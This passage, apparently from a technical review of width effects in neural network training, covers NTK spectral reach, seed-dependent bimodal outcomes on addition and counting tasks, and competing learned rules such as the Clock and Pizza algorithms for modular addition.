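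They also trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets. Across these sets, the loss of a 57-million-parameter model rose and fell much like that of the largest model, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. The 40-million-parameter model matched the pattern less reliably on two question-answering datasets. The larger models also trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

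### Learning from weak directions

If a narrow network misses part of the target, the missing part probably lies in the directions of the NTK with small eigenvalues, which training reaches last. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, introduced a measure of how far training has moved into these directions. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, and K the current NTK with eigenvalues λₖ. Their spectral position is

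χ = gᵀKg / (|g|² Σλₖ) = Σ γₖ² pₖ,

where γₖ² is the share of g that lies in mode k and pₖ is that mode's share of the sum of the eigenvalues. If a kernel has three modes with shares of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, χ is 0.9 while all the error is in the strongest mode and 0.01 when only the weakest remains. The measure is cheap because gᵀKg is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, so nobody has to build the kernel itself.

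Nikolaou and colleagues trained transformers to predict text in short stories and pixels in CIFAR-5m images. In both cases χ fell by orders of magnitude during training, and fell further in larger models. In smaller models it levelled off while training continued, which they interpret as a limit on capacity. They call a model's ability to learn from progressively weaker modes its spectral reach.

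In these runs, larger models were often deeper as well as wider, and the strength of feature learning could vary with width. To isolate the effect of width, the group trained four-layer transformers with widths from 96 to 384 on CIFAR-5m image classification, using μP to keep the strength of feature learning consistent across widths. Wider networks again reached lower values of χ, so differences in feature learning strength don't explain the ordering.

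The result doesn't show that narrow networks permanently miss part of the target. The group plotted χ against compute rather than loss, and a network that learns the same things later would also have a higher χ. Among transformers compared at equal compute, χ moved together with the test loss, which is consistent with either a delay or a permanent gap. χ also depends on the shape of the kernel's spectrum. With 10 equal eigenvalues, χ is 0.1 wherever the error lies, and with 1,000 it is 0.001. Wider networks could therefore have a lower χ because their eigenvalues are more evenly spread. Comparing χ and the full set of eigenvalues at equal loss would help separate these explanations.

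Even if the plateau is a limit on capacity, it needn't be the rank limit of the random-feature model, because the features here keep changing. The sum of the NTK's eigenvalues grew during training and made up for about a factor of ten of the fall in χ. When the group froze randomly initialized features and trained only the last layer, the sum stayed constant. Training the last layer on features from a fully trained model gave a lower χ than using random features.

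### Outcomes that split in two

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that networks of the same width can differ in which abilities they learn, whereas the comparisons so far assume that they learn roughly the same thing. They trained six-layer transformers with widths from 64 to 768, using 200 random seeds at each width, on additions up to a certain length. Once every network had converged on those lengths, they tested it on longer additions. At width 64, no network could do them. At width 128, the networks split abruptly into a group that could and a group that couldn't, and further widening gradually raised the share that could.

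The mean score is a poor summary when some networks succeed and others fail. Suppose that successful networks score 90% and the others 0%. If the chance of success rises from 45% to 55%, the mean rises only from 40.5% to 49.5%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Someone who trains one network per width will probably see a sudden gain at a width that depends on the random seeds.

The variance doesn't help much either. Suppose 70% of networks succeed, with a squared error of 0, and the rest all make the same wrong predictions, with a squared error of 1. The expected loss is 0.3. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, so the usual split assigns 0.09 to finite-width bias and 0.21 to initialization variance. Yet most of the networks have learned the task perfectly, and none has a loss near 0.3 or 0.09.

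A simple model shows how width could change the odds. Imagine a line between initial conditions that lead to success and to failure. The infinite-width network starts at a distance of 0.05 on the successful side, and finite networks are scattered around it with a standard deviation of 1/√N. The share that fail is then:

| Width N | Networks that fail |
|---|---|
| 100 | 31% |
| 400 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 2.3% |
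| 6,400 | 0.003% |

At large width N, the failure rate falls faster than any power of 1/N. An expansion around a single peak can't describe this second group, the networks that fail, even though the scatter that produces it shrinks as 1/√N, as usual. If the infinite-width network started on the failing side, widening the network would make success rarer.

In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count from one number to another and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. Among four-layer networks with widths from 64 to 1,024, mean accuracy first fell and then rose with width. The average score of the successful networks improved throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success. However, Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width and do not mention μP. Under μP with an optimizer such as Adam, the hidden layers' learning rate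 would have been 16 times lower at N = 1,024 than at N = 64. The dip could therefore have come from the learning rate rather than the width.

Scoring answers as right or wrong could have produced the split, so Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of an answer, which varies continuously. The results remained split, most clearly for addition.

They found a similar pattern in pretrained Qwen models after resetting the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights and continuing training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% questions in the mixture, the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and another that scored at least as well as guessing. The copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around the level of guessing or above it. The smaller model's training losses formed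 a single smooth peak, so it was not apparent from the losses that its copies had learned different things.

### When two rules fit the training data

Some training data fit more than one rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that learns to tell stars from moons by their position in the image. Shape would have worked equally well on the training images, and nothing in them indicates which rule is intended.

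Zhao and colleagues studied such a choice in grammar. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second gives a correct question. Networks with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences of this kind. With six layers, most scored 100% and a few scored 0%, so the deeper networks followed a rule more consistently but didn't all learn the same one. The experiment varied only depth, with width fixed at 512.

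Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, did vary width, on addition modulo 59. Their networks usually placed the 59 numbers around circles. In the Clock algorithm, a network adds the angles of the two inputs a and b, as one adds hours on a clock. In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two inputs and finds which slice of the circle contains it. For a circle with angular step w, the scores for a candidate answer c are

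Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza algorithm is unreliable when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Networks compensate by combining several circles. In one example, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of inputs, three circles for 91%, and the full network for all of them.

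Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512 and varied how far each network could use learned attention instead of attending equally to both inputs. More learned attention favoured the Clock algorithm over the Pizza, but wider networks needed more of it to switch. At some intermediate settings, narrow networks therefore tended to use the Clock and wide ones the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. All the networks in this comparison had 100% validation accuracy, so the difference would not have shown in their answers.

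Whether these networks have learned different things depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of one procedure. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and combining groups with different intervals singles out the answer, much as a number can be identified from its remainders after division by several other numbers. On this account, networks of different widths carry out the same procedure in different ways.

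Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues combined μP with a comparison of widths at equal training loss, so their results don't show which rule each width would adopt if training progress and the strength of feature learning were the same. An experiment that controlled for both would need many random starts. For example, if 70% of narrow networks and 90% of wide ones adopted a rule, reliably detecting the difference would take about 60 networks at each width.
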